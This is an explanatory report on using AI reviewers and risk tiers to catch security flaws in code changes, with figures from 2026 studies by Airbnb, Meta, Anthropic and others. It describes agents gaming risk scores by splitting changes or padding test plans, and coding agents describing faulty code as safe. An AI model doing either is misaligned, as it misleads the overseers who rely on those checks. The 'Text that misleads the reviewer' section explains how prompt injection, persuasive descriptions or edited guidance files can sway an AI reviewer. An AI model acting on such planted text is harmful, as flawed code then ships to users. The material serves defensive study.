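A model can raise plausible suspicions about almost any code, so the number of false alarms developers see depends largely on how those suspicions are checked. *From Verdict to Diagnosis* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes PRGuard, a research tool that checks them with a separate model call. This call searches the repository for evidence of every link between the attacker's input and the damage. Ordinary code then blocks the change if the evidence fully supports at least one flaw, comments if the evidence is incomplete, and otherwise approves the change.

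### Comments, blocks and approvals

Anthropic's reviewer, launched in March 2026, posts comments but never approves changes. *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) calls approval "still a human call". The reviewer's check always ends with a neutral result, so it can't block a merge by itself. A team that wants findings to block merges can have its own CI service read the number of findings at each severity, which Anthropic publishes in machine-readable form.

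Since 1 September 2026, every review by GitHub's Copilot reviewer has included an assessment of whether the pull request is ready to approve. The assessment doesn't count toward the merge requirements, but administrators can let Copilot submit approvals that do, according to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026). This option is in public preview and off by default. Administrators can limit it to certain file paths, and new commits dismiss Copilot's approval just as they dismiss a person's.

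If an AI review is only advisory, a person may still catch a flaw it misses, though they may read less carefully after seeing a clean AI review. Nobody else has to look at the change if only one approval is required and Copilot's counts. Limiting AI approvals to certain file paths works well for help pages, but small changes to unremarkable files can be dangerous too. In Airbnb's tests, one model often dismissed tiny changes, such as a new feature flag or an edited configuration file, without opening any other file. Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri note that authorisation flaws often enter unnoticed through such changes.

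### How many flaws they find

Airbnb built its test from flaws that outside researchers, hired testers and its own engineers had found in its live product. The team traced each flaw to the pull request that introduced it, which produced 40 test cases. An agent then reviewed each pull request using Airbnb's production instructions and was not told whether it contained a flaw. GPT-5.5 found 52.5% of the flaws (95% confidence interval 37.5 to 67.1%), Sonnet 4.6 found 32.5% and Opus 4.7 found 17.5%. Newer versions had replaced all three models by the time the paper appeared in November 2026. The test left out flaws that took two pull requests to create.

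The models often missed flaws in code they had read. In one case, Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 both examined a way around an authorisation check. Sonnet described it as an unconventional coding approach, while GPT-5.5 found that anyone could trigger a privileged operation in another user's name without logging in. Opus 4.7 opened no other files for 12 of the 40 changes. *VulContextBench* (2026) similarly found that agents opened the security-critical code and then left it out of their reports.

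The instructions also matter. When Airbnb told the same models to audit the repository systematically, as it stood just before each fix, Sonnet found 71.4% of 49 known flaws and Opus found 36.7%. The task was different and the set of flaws differed slightly, but the results suggest that the models missed flaws partly because they explored too little when they started from a diff.

The largest test, which is newer, comes from *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026). The researchers collected 265 real changes linked to flaws that people later reported. Nearly all of these changes had introduced the flaw. The changes came from nine projects written in C, C++ or Rust, including Firefox and OpenSSL. The researchers credited a model only if it explained the root cause, and they also gave each model a version of the change with the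 flaw repaired. The models were current in autumn 2026.

| Model | Flaws found | Findings per flawed change | Repaired changes with any finding | Cost per review | Minutes per review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 78.1% | 3.1 | 92.5% | $3.20 | 12.6 |
| GPT-6 sol | 76.2% | 3.1 | 82.6% | $0.60 | 3.3 |
| GLM 5.3 | 74.7% | 3.6 | 97.4% | $4.99 | 20.8 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 74.0% | 2.6 | 85.3% | $0.44 | 1.4 |
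| Claude Sonnet 5 | 59.2% | 2.2 | 92.8% | $0.83 | 5.5 |
| GPT-5.6 sol | 55.8% | 1.7 | 59.6% | $0.74 | 2.7 |
| GPT-6 luna | 55.5% | 1.6 | 63.4% | $0.02 | 2.7 |
| MiniMax M3 | 32.5% | 2.2 | 75.8% | $3.33 | 11.5 |

The differences among the top four are too small to rank them. These scores look much better than Airbnb's, probably in part because the models are newer, but the kinds of flaw also differ. Nearly half of the 265 flaws were memory errors, of which the models found 73.1% on average. They found only 51.5% of the logic errors, the category closest to a missing ownership check, so a web shop should expect lower scores than the overall ones. The models may also have seen some of these public flaws in training, though Yang and colleagues found no clear drop in scores on flaws fixed after the models' training data ended.

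Chen and colleagues tested reviewers on missing checks. CodeRabbit, a widely used commercial AI reviewer, blocked 9 of 14 pull requests that lacked a necessary safeguard, but identified the actual flaw in only 3. One change in the study accepted an identifier from the user without checking that it belonged to the current project, almost exactly the web shop's flaw. The reviewer blocked it because of an unrelated problem with how the user's browser displayed a secret. If the developer fixes the reported problem and the next review passes, the change is merged with the original flaw.

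Blocking rates overstate how well AI reviewers work. In 68% of the misses that Yang and colleagues recorded, the model had reported a different problem in a file involved in the flaw. In Chen and colleagues' comparison, CodeRabbit identified none of the seven flaws whose evidence lay outside the changed files. PRGuard, running on DeepSeek v4-pro, identified 9 of the 14 missing checks, but the researchers were testing their own tool, and it had discovered some of the test cases itself. CodeQL, GitHub's static analyser, identified none of the 21 flaws to which its ready-made security rules applied. AI reviewers can thus find flaws that ready-made rules miss, but not reliably.

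### Why most alarms can be false

As with the scanner, most of an AI reviewer's alarms can be false even if it finds more of the flaws. Suppose, for illustration, that it finds 80% of the flaws in the same team's 310 daily changes, 2% of which are flawed, and wrongly flags 5% of the sound ones. It raises about 5 true alarms and 15 false ones a day. In general:

share of alarms that are correct = (p × r) ÷ (p × r + (1 − p) × f)

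Here p is the share of changes with a flaw, r the share of flaws found, and f the share of sound changes flagged.

| Illustrative case (310 changes a day) | Changes with a flaw | Flaws found | Sound changes flagged | True alarms per day | False alarms per day | Alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 2% | 80% | 5% | 5.0 | 15.2 | 25% |
| Every flaw found | 2% | 100% | 5% | 6.2 | 15.2 | 29% |
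| Fewer false alarms | 2% | 80% | 1% | 5.0 | 3.0 | 62% |
| Fewer flawed changes | 0.5% | 80% | 5% | 1.2 | 15.4 | 7% |
| Many flawed changes | 15% | 80% | 5% | 37.2 | 13.2 | 74% |

Finding every flaw would barely increase the share of alarms that are correct, because nearly all the false alarms come from the 304 sound changes. If a team uses the same model only on its riskiest changes, where flaws are more common, a much larger share of the alarms will be correct.

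When a review raises no alarm, the chance that the change has a flaw falls from 2% to about 0.4%, because about 1.2 of the roughly 290 such changes a day are flawed. Whether this risk is low enough for automatic approval depends on what the code protects.

The starting point is probably optimistic, because reviewers that find more flaws also tend to flag more sound changes. Yang and colleagues asked most of their models to report every plausible failure and state any uncertainty. Grok 4.6 found 78.1% of the flaws this way, but it reported something in 92.5% of the repaired changes. Some of those reports may describe other real flaws, but a team that blocked a merge on any finding would block almost every change. Airbnb instead tells its model to drop findings it is less than 70% confident about, and to miss a theoretical problem rather than add noise. In an extreme case from *Detecting Vulnerability-Inducing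 Commits via Multi-Stage Reasoning with LLM-Based Agents* (2026), 86% of the alarms from the older model DeepSeek-V3.2 were correct, but it found only 6% of the flawed changes.

Of the systems measured, PRGuard running on DeepSeek v4-pro is the closest to the example. It blocked 49 of 63 flawed changes (78%) and 4 of 50 repaired ones (8%). With GPT-5.5, it blocked 43 of the flawed changes and 5 of the repaired ones. In 37 of the 63 flawed changes, the diff showed a protection being removed, which makes the flaw easier to detect. CodeRabbit wrongly blocked none of the six repaired changes it received, but six are too few to establish that it rarely blocks sound changes, since a reviewer that wrongly blocks one in five would still pass all six about a quarter of the time.

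Anthropic reports that its engineers mark less than 1% of its AI reviewer's findings as incorrect. That figure covers bugs of every kind, which are far more common than security flaws, so a larger share of findings should be correct than in a review for security flaws alone. Some engineers may also ignore wrong findings without marking them, which would make the figure too low.

### Cost and repeatability

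At the prices in the table, reviewing 310 changes a day would cost about $136 with Opus 5.5 and about $6 with GPT-6 luna. Anthropic's commercial reviewer, which uses several agents, averages $15 to $25 a review, or $4,650 to $7,750 a day. InfoQ (2026) reported doubts about whether this price and the average wait of 20 minutes would suit teams with many changes. One person reading the same changes at Fagan's pace would need about 126 hours, so the commercial reviewer costs $37 to $62 for each hour of reading it replaces, which is probably less than an engineer costs. Reviews can run in parallel, so the 20-minute wait doesn't limit how many changes a team merges, but an agent that needs three rounds of corrections will wait an hour in total.

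Spending more doesn't reliably improve detection. Yang and colleagues also ran two models inside tools built for security review. Anthropic's tool raised Opus 5.5's detection rate from 73.8% to 81.5% on the changes it completed, at about ten times the median cost. OpenAI's tool lowered GPT-5.6 sol's rate by 8.3 points at five times the average cost, mostly because it more often reported nothing.

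The studies provide little information about how much results vary between runs. Language models can give different answers to the same question, yet Airbnb's results and those of Yang and colleagues come from single runs. After Airbnb revised its instructions, GPT-5.5's rate rose from 52.5% to 57.5%, a difference of two flaws out of 40. Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri regard a difference that small as noise.

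An author who can rerun the review until it passes may get a real flaw through, as can happen with flaky tests. The gate should therefore keep the findings from every run until somebody resolves them.

### Shared blind spots

Adding a second reviewer seems an obvious remedy for missed flaws. If two reviewers each miss 20% of flaws and their errors are independent, they both miss only 4% (0.2 × 0.2). If they miss the same flaws, they still miss 20%, and the second review adds nothing. For two reviewers that each miss a share m:

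share missed by both = m² + c × m × (1 − m)

Here c is the correlation between their misses, from 0 (independent) to 1 (identical). A correlation of 0.5 gives 12%.

Yang and colleagues found strong evidence that the models tend to miss the same flaws. All eight models missed the same 23 of the 265 flaws. If their errors were independent, the expected number, based on their individual miss rates, would be about 0.05. The researchers can't tell whether these flaws are hard to find, whether the models share gaps from similar training, or whether the grading was too strict, in which case the true overlap is smaller.

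Combining models still helps up to a point. Grok 4.6 alone missed 58 flaws, while Grok, GPT-6 sol and GLM 5.3 together missed 27. If the models' misses were independent, all three would have missed only 3 or 4 of the same flaws. Adding the other five models caught only four more.

An older model from the same company can be a poor second reviewer. GPT-5.6 sol found 56% of all the flaws but only four of the 63 that GPT-6 sol missed. If the two models' errors were independent, it should have caught about 35. Grok and GLM together caught 36 of the 63, but they are two stronger models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of coming from the same company. A team choosing a second reviewer should still check how many new flaws it finds, because its overall score can mislead.

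Airbnb's three models also all consistently missed errors in business logic, ways to exhaust a system's resources, known vulnerabilities in libraries, fields that only the company knows to be confidential, and attacks that pass through several services. A dependency scanner already checks for vulnerable libraries. The team has to write down which fields are confidential, as the web shop did with its order files.

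None of these measurements shows what happens when the reviewer runs on the same model as the agent that wrote the code, as may have happened at Bashi AI. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) proposes, as future work, an experiment comparing reviewers that use the same model, a related model and an independent one. Meanwhile, GitHub (2026) has extended Copilot's automatic reviews to pull requests from bots, including Copilot's own coding agent.

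Models may also favour their own output when they grade it. Yang and colleagues used Opus 5.5 to grade all the reports, including its own, and compared its verdicts with those of Sonnet 4.6. On Opus 5.5's own reports, the two disagreed seven times, with Opus more generous in four cases and stricter in three. That shows no clear self-preference, but Anthropic makes both graders, so they could share a bias. The graders also had a description of the flaw to compare against, which a reviewer of new code doesn't have.

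### Text that misleads the reviewer

An AI reviewer reads everything in a change as text, including the title, description and code comments. An author can use that text to influence the verdict by planting instructions (prompt injection) or by giving a convincing account of why the change is safe.

Yang and colleagues summarise two 2026 studies of the second method. Melo and colleagues built a test called SEVRA-Bench by undoing old security fixes and giving the resulting pull requests persuasive descriptions. Alexopoulos and colleagues showed that such framing biases security reviews by language models. A coding agent could cause the same bias by accident, because it usually describes its own changes and may describe faulty code as safe.

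Some files in a repository are meant to instruct the AI reviewer. According to GitHub (2026), Copilot's reviewer has taken guidance from files named `REVIEW.md`, `CLAUDE.md` and `GEMINI.md` since July 2026. If a reviewer uses a version of these files edited in the change under review, the change's author can rewrite the standard for their own review. It is safer for the reviewer to read the guidance from the main branch and for any edits to it to require a human code owner's approval.

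Chen and colleagues treat everything the change's author controls as untrusted. If the author writes in a comment that another function has already checked the user's permission, the reviewer has to find that check in the code. The reviewer can't take tests on trust either, because they may contain the same mistaken assumption as the program. PRGuard also works on a sealed copy of the repository, runs none of the repository's code and doesn't let the change direct it to anything on the network. This limits what a manipulated model can do, but Chen and colleagues acknowledge that misleading text can still distort its judgement.

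A team could also run a second review with the description and comments removed and ask a person to look if the results differ. Without them, the AI reviewer would know less about what the change is for, so some differences would be harmless. Keeping required checks that don't interpret prose is more dependable. For example, the web shop's ownership test fails if Anna can download Ben's orders, whatever the description says.

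### The case for replacing human review

In June 2026, Monperrus argued that AI agents should take over most code review. He would keep human approval for high-risk changes, new architecture and regulated code for which a named person must be legally accountable.

The first is that agents can serve every purpose of review at lower cost and higher volume. For security, he points to results in which AI systems outperform human reviewers on standard tests. AI reviewers still missed many flaws in the measurements above, but this doesn't refute him, because people miss many too. Participants in Braz and colleagues' experiment found few of the planted flaws when they weren't told to focus on security. None of the 2026 tests above had people review the same changes, so they don't establish whether people or AI systems review real code better.

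The premise is weaker for the spread of knowledge. Monperrus expects agents to write better explanations than a busy colleague would, and suggests pair programming and mentoring to replace the lost informal conversations. Some practitioners whose writing Agarwal and colleagues analysed warn that developers who stop reviewing code also stop building an understanding of it. This is opinion rather than measurement, but it points to a difficulty in Monperrus's plan, because he relies on people to judge the hardest changes and many of them learned to do so by reviewing ordinary ones.

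Monperrus's second premise is that having people review all the code agents write is a dead end, because reviewers can't keep up and their approvals become rubber stamps. The growth in silent approvals at He and colleagues' company supports his point about volume. But the failure of universal human review doesn't show that agents can safely decide which changes need a person. Monperrus would involve people when an agent flags uncertainty or a change crosses a set risk threshold. Airbnb's results suggest that the first trigger can fail, because when Opus 4.7 returned an empty report without opening any file, it gave no sign that a person should look closer. The risk threshold therefore has to work even when the reviewing model reports no uncertainty.

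The third premise is that human review now costs more than it is worth. Monperrus cites estimates that developers at large organisations spend 10 to 15% of their working hours on it, and describes agents' reviews as "instantaneous, deterministic, and auditable", although Anthropic's take 20 minutes on average and Airbnb's researchers report that results vary between runs. The economic argument still holds, since 20 minutes is much shorter than the day or more that many changes wait for a person.

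The illustrative numbers are also consistent with his view. In the earlier count of escaped flaws, reviewers at the higher volume caught about 2.1 flaws a day, or one for every 100 changes they read. If an AI reviewer had already removed 80% of the flaws, they would catch about 0.4 a day with the same effort, or one for every 500 changes. They would catch fewer if they missed the same flaws as the AI, and more if they concentrated on changes that AI reviewers handle badly, such as those that depend on business rules or on code in several services.

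Monperrus also responds to the objection that agents miss flaws, proposing that several independent agents must all approve a change. The overlap that Yang and colleagues measured limits how much this can help, and each added reviewer increases the number of false alarms. If three reviewers each independently flag 5% of sound changes by mistake, together they flag about 14%, or 43 changes a day. Another objection is that agents may share the blind spots of the model that wrote the code, and Monperrus responds that security reviews should use models specialised in security. This may help, but the two models' errors may still not be independent.

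Monperrus is least able to answer the objection about deliberate attacks. Nearly all of the flaws in Airbnb's test and in Yang and colleagues' collection appear to be honest mistakes, so a high score on them is weak evidence that a reviewer would catch an author who is trying to get past it. Monperrus acknowledges that nobody has a complete defence against prompt injection and that it creates a risk human reviewers don't face. People can also be deceived, but the same text won't deceive every human reviewer, whereas a weakness in a widely used AI reviewer exists at every company that relies on it.

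## Deciding which changes need closer review

Monperrus proposes using a risk threshold to select which changes a person still examines. Meta and Anthropic already do something similar by sorting changes into risk tiers. In a simple version, changes in the lowest tier merge as soon as the required checks pass, changes in the middle tier also need an AI review, and changes in the top tier wait for a person to review them.

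Written rules or a model trained on past changes can assign each change to a review tier. Rules are predictable and easy to inspect, but they cover only the dangers that the people who wrote them anticipated. A model can pick up patterns that nobody wrote down, but only for the kinds of problems in its training data.

### Signals of risk

Both approaches can draw on the same signals:

- Files touched. Login code, payment code, tests and CI configuration are more sensitive than help pages.
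- Permissions. A change may alter what customers, employees or other programs can do, including the agent itself.
- Data reached. The edited code may be able to read or send private data, even if the edit doesn't mention it.
- New dependencies. Each one adds code that nobody at the company wrote.
- Reversibility. A team can switch off a new page layout, but it can't take back a leaked order.
- Size, in lines or files.
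- Origin of the task. A stranger may have planted instructions in a public issue.

Size is the easiest feature of a change to measure. *Collaborator or Assistant?* (2026), a study of agents' pull requests, suggests that some teams could review only pull requests above a certain number of files or lines. At Amazon's Prime Video, however, size predicted incidents poorly. In *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features*, Kurup, Vyas and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 149 changes that had caused incidents and 2,831 that had not. The model's F1 score, which has a maximum of 1, combines the share of its alarms that are correct with the share of risky changes it finds. It scored 0.565 with size measures alone and 0.809 with measures of the code itself, such as how deeply its conditions are nested. Removing the size measures from the full model made practically no difference.

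*Linux Kernel Recency Matters, CVE Severity Doesn't, and History Fades* (2026) found that Linux kernel commits that introduced vulnerabilities were much larger than those that fixed them. But fixes are unusually small, so this doesn't show that commits that introduce vulnerabilities are larger than ordinary ones. It is reasonable to raise a change's tier because it is large, but small size is a poor reason to lower it.

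### Meta's risk score

Experts at Meta used to list risky folders by hand, and the company held back changes to those folders during busy periods such as Black Friday. The lists needed constant updating and applied even to edits to comments. *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* (Abreu, Murali and colleagues, 2024) describes the models that replaced the lists. They give each change a Diff Risk Score, which estimates how likely it is to cause a serious incident. The first model was a regression on about a dozen properties, such as the number of files, the author's experience and earlier incidents in the same folder. The best of the later models is a language model trained on past changes that did or did not cause incidents. Its inputs are the change's title, the author's test plan and the code.

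The researchers tested the models on 181,052 changes from July to early October 2023, of which 305 (0.17%) had caused serious incidents. The 5% of changes that the best model scored as riskiest included 26.2% of the incident-causing changes. Because incidents are so rare, fewer than one in a hundred of the changes in that 5% had caused one. The riskiest half included 88.5% of the incident-causing changes, which left about 35 in the other half over the three months.

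Meta now also uses the score to skip human review. Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta*, describe a system called RADAR that had reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720 of them. Its requirements depend on where a change comes from:

- Mechanical rewrites by a conventional program can merge without individual review once people have approved the program.
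- Meta's agents work from runbooks, which are prepared instructions for one type of task. A runbook qualifies after 60 days with no incidents and few reverts or rejections. Its changes must score among the safest 20%, or the safest 50% for runbooks with a strong record.
- Changes by people must score among the safest 5% by default. The author can then merge immediately and have a colleague review the change afterwards, and stricter criteria can waive even that.

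For all changes except the mechanical rewrites, an AI reviewer must also report a confidence of at least 8 out of 10 and no sign of risk. A person always reviews open-source code and code covered by financial-reporting rules.

Meta reports that changes handled by RADAR had one third of the revert rate of other changes and one fiftieth of the incident rate. (It also reports cutting the median time to close a change by "over 330%", which is impossible as written.) Selection probably explains much of the difference, and Adams and colleagues acknowledge that Meta did not assign changes to RADAR at random. In the 2023 test, incident-causing changes were about eight times as common in the half scored as riskier as in the safer half, and RADAR uses other criteria in addition to the score. The results suggest that RADAR picks safe changes, as intended, but don't show what human review would have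 added.

The evidence is stronger for the riskiest changes. *Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale* (Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial on 15,794 changes from the riskiest 5% at Meta. Half of them got an extra expert reviewer and a warning that the code's author could bypass by giving a reason. Reviewers wrote 9% more long comments on these changes and code authors abandoned 13% more of them, while the time from publication to merge rose by only 0.45%. The trial measured discussion and risk scores but did not measure incidents.

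For security, the main weakness is the training data. Meta counts serious privacy and security problems as incidents only once somebody notices them, so the web shop's unprotected download route would have entered the training data as a safe change. *DRS-OSS* (2025), an open-source risk scorer, is trained by default on known bugs in Apache projects, so it has a similar gap. A team that uses such a score for security also needs rules based on what the code can reach.

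### Anthropic's tiers

Anthropic decides how closely to review a change mainly by which part of the code it touches. In *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (Willison, 2026), two team members say that a code owner must approve every change to the most critical parts, such as the standing instructions Claude Code gives its model. AI review is enough for the product's "outer layers". Fung, who directs the team's engineering, says in *Running an AI-native engineering org* (2026) that she also has human experts review security-sensitive code.

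The team began with human review of everything. Over more than six months, it moved groups of files to AI review once the AI reviewer was catching "100% of the issues there", according to team member Cat Wu. She didn't say how many issues that was. If people had found five issues in a group of files and the AI reviewer caught all five, its true catch rate could still be as low as 55% at the 95% confidence level. This calculation also leaves out any issues that nobody found.

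*How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle*, by Clinton, Anthropic's deputy security chief, describes a company-wide system in which some entire codebases require human approval. In the others, Anthropic logs the reasons for each automatic approval, and people review a sample weighted towards risky changes. New AI reviewers may only comment until they have earned trust, and the security team tests them by trying to insert malicious changes.

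Clinton reports that the current automated reviews would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. That figure comes from Anthropic, which sells the tools involved. Clinton also claims that narrowly focused review agents don't share blind spots, but offers no measurements. Yang and colleagues found considerable overlap even between models from different companies.

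### One set of rules for four changes

The web shop could start with the rules below and use the highest tier that any of them gives.

1. A person with security knowledge reviews changes to logins, permissions, private data, CI or deployment configuration, the list of code owners, or these rules. The same applies to changes that add a route or a package, or that the team could not undo.
2. An AI reviewer examines every other change that can affect what the program does, and passes it to a person if it finds a possible vulnerability.
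3. All other changes merge after the required checks.
4. If the task came from outside the company, the change moves up one tier.

Suppose employees request these four changes:

| Change | Lines edited | Deciding signal | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected comment | 1 | The program is identical without its comments | Automatic |
| Update of an existing library | 2 | The shop will run new outside code | AI review |
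| Login through an emailed link | 400 | Permissions, private data and a new route | Person |
| Deployment tool switched from a fixed version to the latest one | 1 | Deployment configuration | Person |

Some comments are commands, such as those that make a static analyser skip the next line. The tool that compares the old and new versions of the code must treat these comments as code.

A library update may change thousands of lines inside the library, even though the diff shows only a new version number. Danjou, whose company sells merge automation, would merge such an update automatically if it passes the tests and the dependency scan and has a clean list of changes (*The Code Review Bottleneck Is You*, 2026). However, the scan finds only known problems, and whoever publishes a malicious release also writes its list of changes. The AI reviewer should therefore compare the library's old and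 new source code.

The new login path clearly needs human review, but the deployment edit is easy to underestimate because it is as small as the corrected comment. The shop used to deploy with one exact version of a third-party tool. After the edit, it runs whatever version the tool's maintainer published last, on a machine that holds the shop's deployment passwords. An attacker who takes over the maintainer's account can steal those passwords without submitting anything to the shop.

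A general risk score may not cover configuration changes. Meta's *The state of the research* (2025) reports that they are another large cause of incidents and that the company is building separate models for them.

### Three harmless changes that open a vulnerability

These rules judge one change at a time. They rely on the assumption that a reviewer can judge a change apart from other changes. Changes merged at the same moment can conflict, but changes made months apart can also combine. Suppose the web shop makes three:

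1. In March, it starts emailing customers a link to their order file. The link contains a long random code, works without a login and expires after 30 days. A person confirms that nobody could guess the code and approves the change.
2. In April, it lets outside support contractors read the error log. A person checks that the log holds only times, page names and error numbers, and approves the change.
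3. In May, an agent investigating failed downloads makes the log record the full web address of every failed request. An AI reviewer sees one more line of logging and approves it.

If a download now fails because the server is busy, any contractor can copy the link from the log and fetch the customer's orders. The ownership test would still pass, because Anna doesn't have the code from Ben's link. The March and April approvals were sound when people gave them. The logging change completed the vulnerability but received the least scrutiny, because extra logging looks routine. RADAR's AI reviewer, for instance, counts added logging as a sign that a change is safe.

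It is unclear how often vulnerabilities build up over several commits. *CrossCommitVuln-Bench* (2026) started from 696 serious vulnerabilities in Python packages with known fixes and examined the 30 that looked most likely to have built up this way. In 23 of them, the faulty lines came from more than one commit. That is about 3% of the 696, but the researchers did not check most of the others this way. Even in those 23, a single commit may have been harmful on its own. Airbnb's test excluded flaws that build up over several commits, so it doesn't show whether AI reviewers catch them.

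In principle, the May reviewer could have found the problem, since the other two changes were already in place. But even Chen and colleagues, whose reviewer also searches unchanged code, assume that the code in the repository before the pull request is trustworthy. This assumption helps an attacker whose earlier changes have already been merged.

### Reviewing accumulated changes

In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) applied safety methods from other industries to a generic AI company that uses coding agents. Working from public documents, they found that reviewers judge code changes individually and that nobody is clearly responsible for how security rules drift over time.

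One response is to review each component periodically, comparing it with the last version a person reviewed. This would not be enough for the web shop, because the vulnerability involves the emailed links, the log and the contractors' access together. Reviewing each separately would repeat the original mistake. A better method is to start with the order files and list everywhere they or links to them can now go.

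This review can't cover every line. If 60% of the illustrative team's 310 daily changes merge without a person reviewing them, and each has 61 lines, about 11,300 unreviewed lines accumulate each day. Reading them at Fagan's pace would take 76 hours, so the reviewer has to concentrate on new routes, permissions and movements of private data.

Teams can also keep their threat model up to date. A threat model lists what attackers might want, how they could reach it and what stops them. The April approval depended on the log containing no secrets. If the reviewer had written this down, the team could have added a required check that deliberately makes a download fail, then searches the log for the link's code. The May change would have failed that check. Clinton mentions similar tests at Anthropic for properties such as one user never being able to read another's data.

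Finally, a team can limit how many unreviewed changes a component may accumulate. After 50 automatic merges, say, the next change waits until a person has reviewed the component. RADAR's limits of 10 to 2,000 changes per runbook per day don't do this, because they reset every day. At the highest limit, one runbook could merge 10,000 changes in a working week. Strict limits on every component would bring back the review queue, so they make most sense for components that handle private data or permissions.

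### Changes in the wrong tier

Putting a change in too high a tier wastes some of a reviewer's time, but a change in too low a tier may never get a proper review. Kamalı and colleagues propose checking the sorting decisions separately. A team could use written rules and a trained model to assign each change two tiers, apply the higher one, and have a person examine some of the cases where the two tiers differ.

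Authors also have reasons to aim for a low tier. *A Preliminary Study on Explaining Risk of Code Changes* (Liu, Jabre and colleagues, 2026) includes a screenshot of Meta's review page in which the tool flags a change for its size and its two-character test plan, and recommends "incremental smaller changes". An agent can split the change and write a longer plan without making the code any safer. In the randomized trial, Paraspatki and colleagues found that 9.56% more changes ended below the high-risk threshold when authors faced the extra reviewer. They interpret this as reduced risk, and many of the changes probably did improve, but a lower score doesn't prove it.

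Splitting a large change is often good practice because small changes are easier to read, so a ban would do harm. The team can instead calculate the review tier from all the changes made for the same task, or to the same files in the past week.

Labels are even easier to manipulate. RADAR does not automatically merge changes from runbooks with "test" in their names, so that people still oversee changes to test infrastructure, but a runbook with another name could edit the same files. The tier should depend on what the diff does, and its author should not be able to edit the label or the rules.

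Reviewers can also look in the wrong place within a change. Liu and colleagues' tool highlights the parts of a change that its risk model focuses on, but it scores test files as zero because they rarely cause outages. A reviewer who reads only the highlighted parts would miss a weakened security test.

### Auditing the automatic tier

Random audits can show how many flaws the automatic tier lets through. The team draws merged changes at random and has security reviewers examine them closely. If a share p of the changes is flawed and the reviewers miss nothing, then

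chance of finding no flaws in n changes = (1 − p)ⁿ

If an audit of 300 changes finds no flaws, the team can be 95% confident that the flaw rate is below about 1%, because at a rate of 1% the chance of finding none in 300 changes is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. For any audit of n changes that finds no flaws, the upper limit on the flaw rate at 95% confidence is roughly 3 ÷ n.

This upper bound holds only if the auditors would have found the flaws. If they catch only half, the bound doubles. Reviewers who are not told to look for security flaws may catch one in eight, and if the auditors do no better, the bound is eight times as high.

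| Changes audited | Flaws found | Upper bound if auditors catch all flaws | If they catch half | If they catch one in eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 3.0% | 5.9% | 23.6% |
| 300 | 0 | 1.0% | 2.0% | 7.9% |
| 300 | 1 | 1.6% | 3.1% | 12.6% |
| 3,000 | 0 | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.8% |

A bound of 1% is not very reassuring at high volume, because 186 automatic merges aday could still include nearly two flawed changes. Reading the 300 changes needed for that bound, at 61 lines each and Fagan's pace, takes 122 hours, or about three weeks for one person. A bound of 0.1% would take ten times as long.

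The team can estimate the auditors' catch rate by adding changes with known flaws to the audit sample, but not to the product. If the auditors find 10 of 20 planted flaws, the best estimate is 50%, but the true rate could plausibly be as low as 27%. At that lower rate, the bound for 300 clean changes would be nearly 4%.

A sample weighted towards risky changes, like Anthropic's, finds more flaws for the same effort, but the team has to correct for the weighting when estimating the total number of flaws. If auditors read one in ten sensitive changes and one in a hundred others, each flaw found in a sensitive change represents about 10 flaws, and each flaw found elsewhere represents about 100.

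Audits are a weak defence against a deliberate attacker, because if a team audits 1% of changes, any one malicious change has a 99% chance of escaping. An auditor who examines changes one at a time may also miss vulnerabilities that build up over several changes. A clean result applies only to the tier as it was when the team drew the sample. When Meta raised RADAR's threshold from the safest 25% of changes to the safest 50%, it admitted changes that its own model scored as riskier, which no earlier audit could have covered.

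## Verification after merge and during release

The vulnerability in the web shop's error log built up through three changes over three months. Changes that merge within the same hour can also combine to create a vulnerability, but a team can test for that more easily because it can run its checks on the combined code straight away.

### Changes that pass alone and fail together

Suppose the web shop checks twice who owns an order file, once in the route that answers the customer's request and again in the function that fetches the file. An agent tidying the routes removes the first check because the function repeats it. The same morning, another agent removes the second check because the route already has one. Each change passes the ownership test on its own. The two edits are in different files, so Git, the version control system most teams use, combines them without reporting a conflict,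 which leaves the shop with no ownership check.

In *Keeping Master Green at Scale* (Ananthanarayanan, Saeida Ardekani and colleagues, 2019), Uber engineers measured how often ordinary changes clash in this way, using nine months of changes to the company's Android and iOS code. They counted a clash only if the earlier changes worked together, the last change worked by itself, and the whole set failed. Two pending changes that touched the same logical part of the code had about a 5% chance of clashing, and 16 such changes had about a 40% chance.

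Changes based on older versions of main were also riskier. If the version was between one and ten hours old, the change had a 10 to 20% chance of breaking the current main. This matters for agents that work on a branch for hours while dozens of other branches merge.

These figures count any failed build or test, and most such failures are unrelated to security. A clash that removes both ownership checks would be counted only if a test covered ownership.

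### Merge queues and speculative testing

A merge queue prevents these clashes by testing each change on top of the ones that will merge ahead of it. In the web shop, the second agent's edit would fail the ownership test and not merge.

daily.dev's *Inside Atlassian’s merge queues* summarises the software company Atlassian's experience with queues in more than 70 large repositories. Failures caused by changes that clash only in combination fell from 7–10% to nearly zero.

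The drawback of testing changes one at a time is that it is slow. If each test takes ten minutes, the queue admits at most 144 changes a day, so if 310 arrive each day, the backlog grows by 166 a day. Ananthanarayanan and colleagues give a more extreme example, in which a thousand changes arrive in one day, each needs 30 minutes of testing, and the last one waits more than 20 days.

Uber's SubmitQueue system avoids much of this wait by testing a change before the results for the changes ahead of it are known. For example, two changes, C1 and C2, might be waiting while the current main version is H.

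1. The system tests H + C1.
2. At the same time, it tests H + C1 + C2, on the assumption that C1 will pass.
3. If C1 passes, it merges, and the result for C2 is already on its way.
4. If C1 fails, the system discards the second result and tests H + C2.

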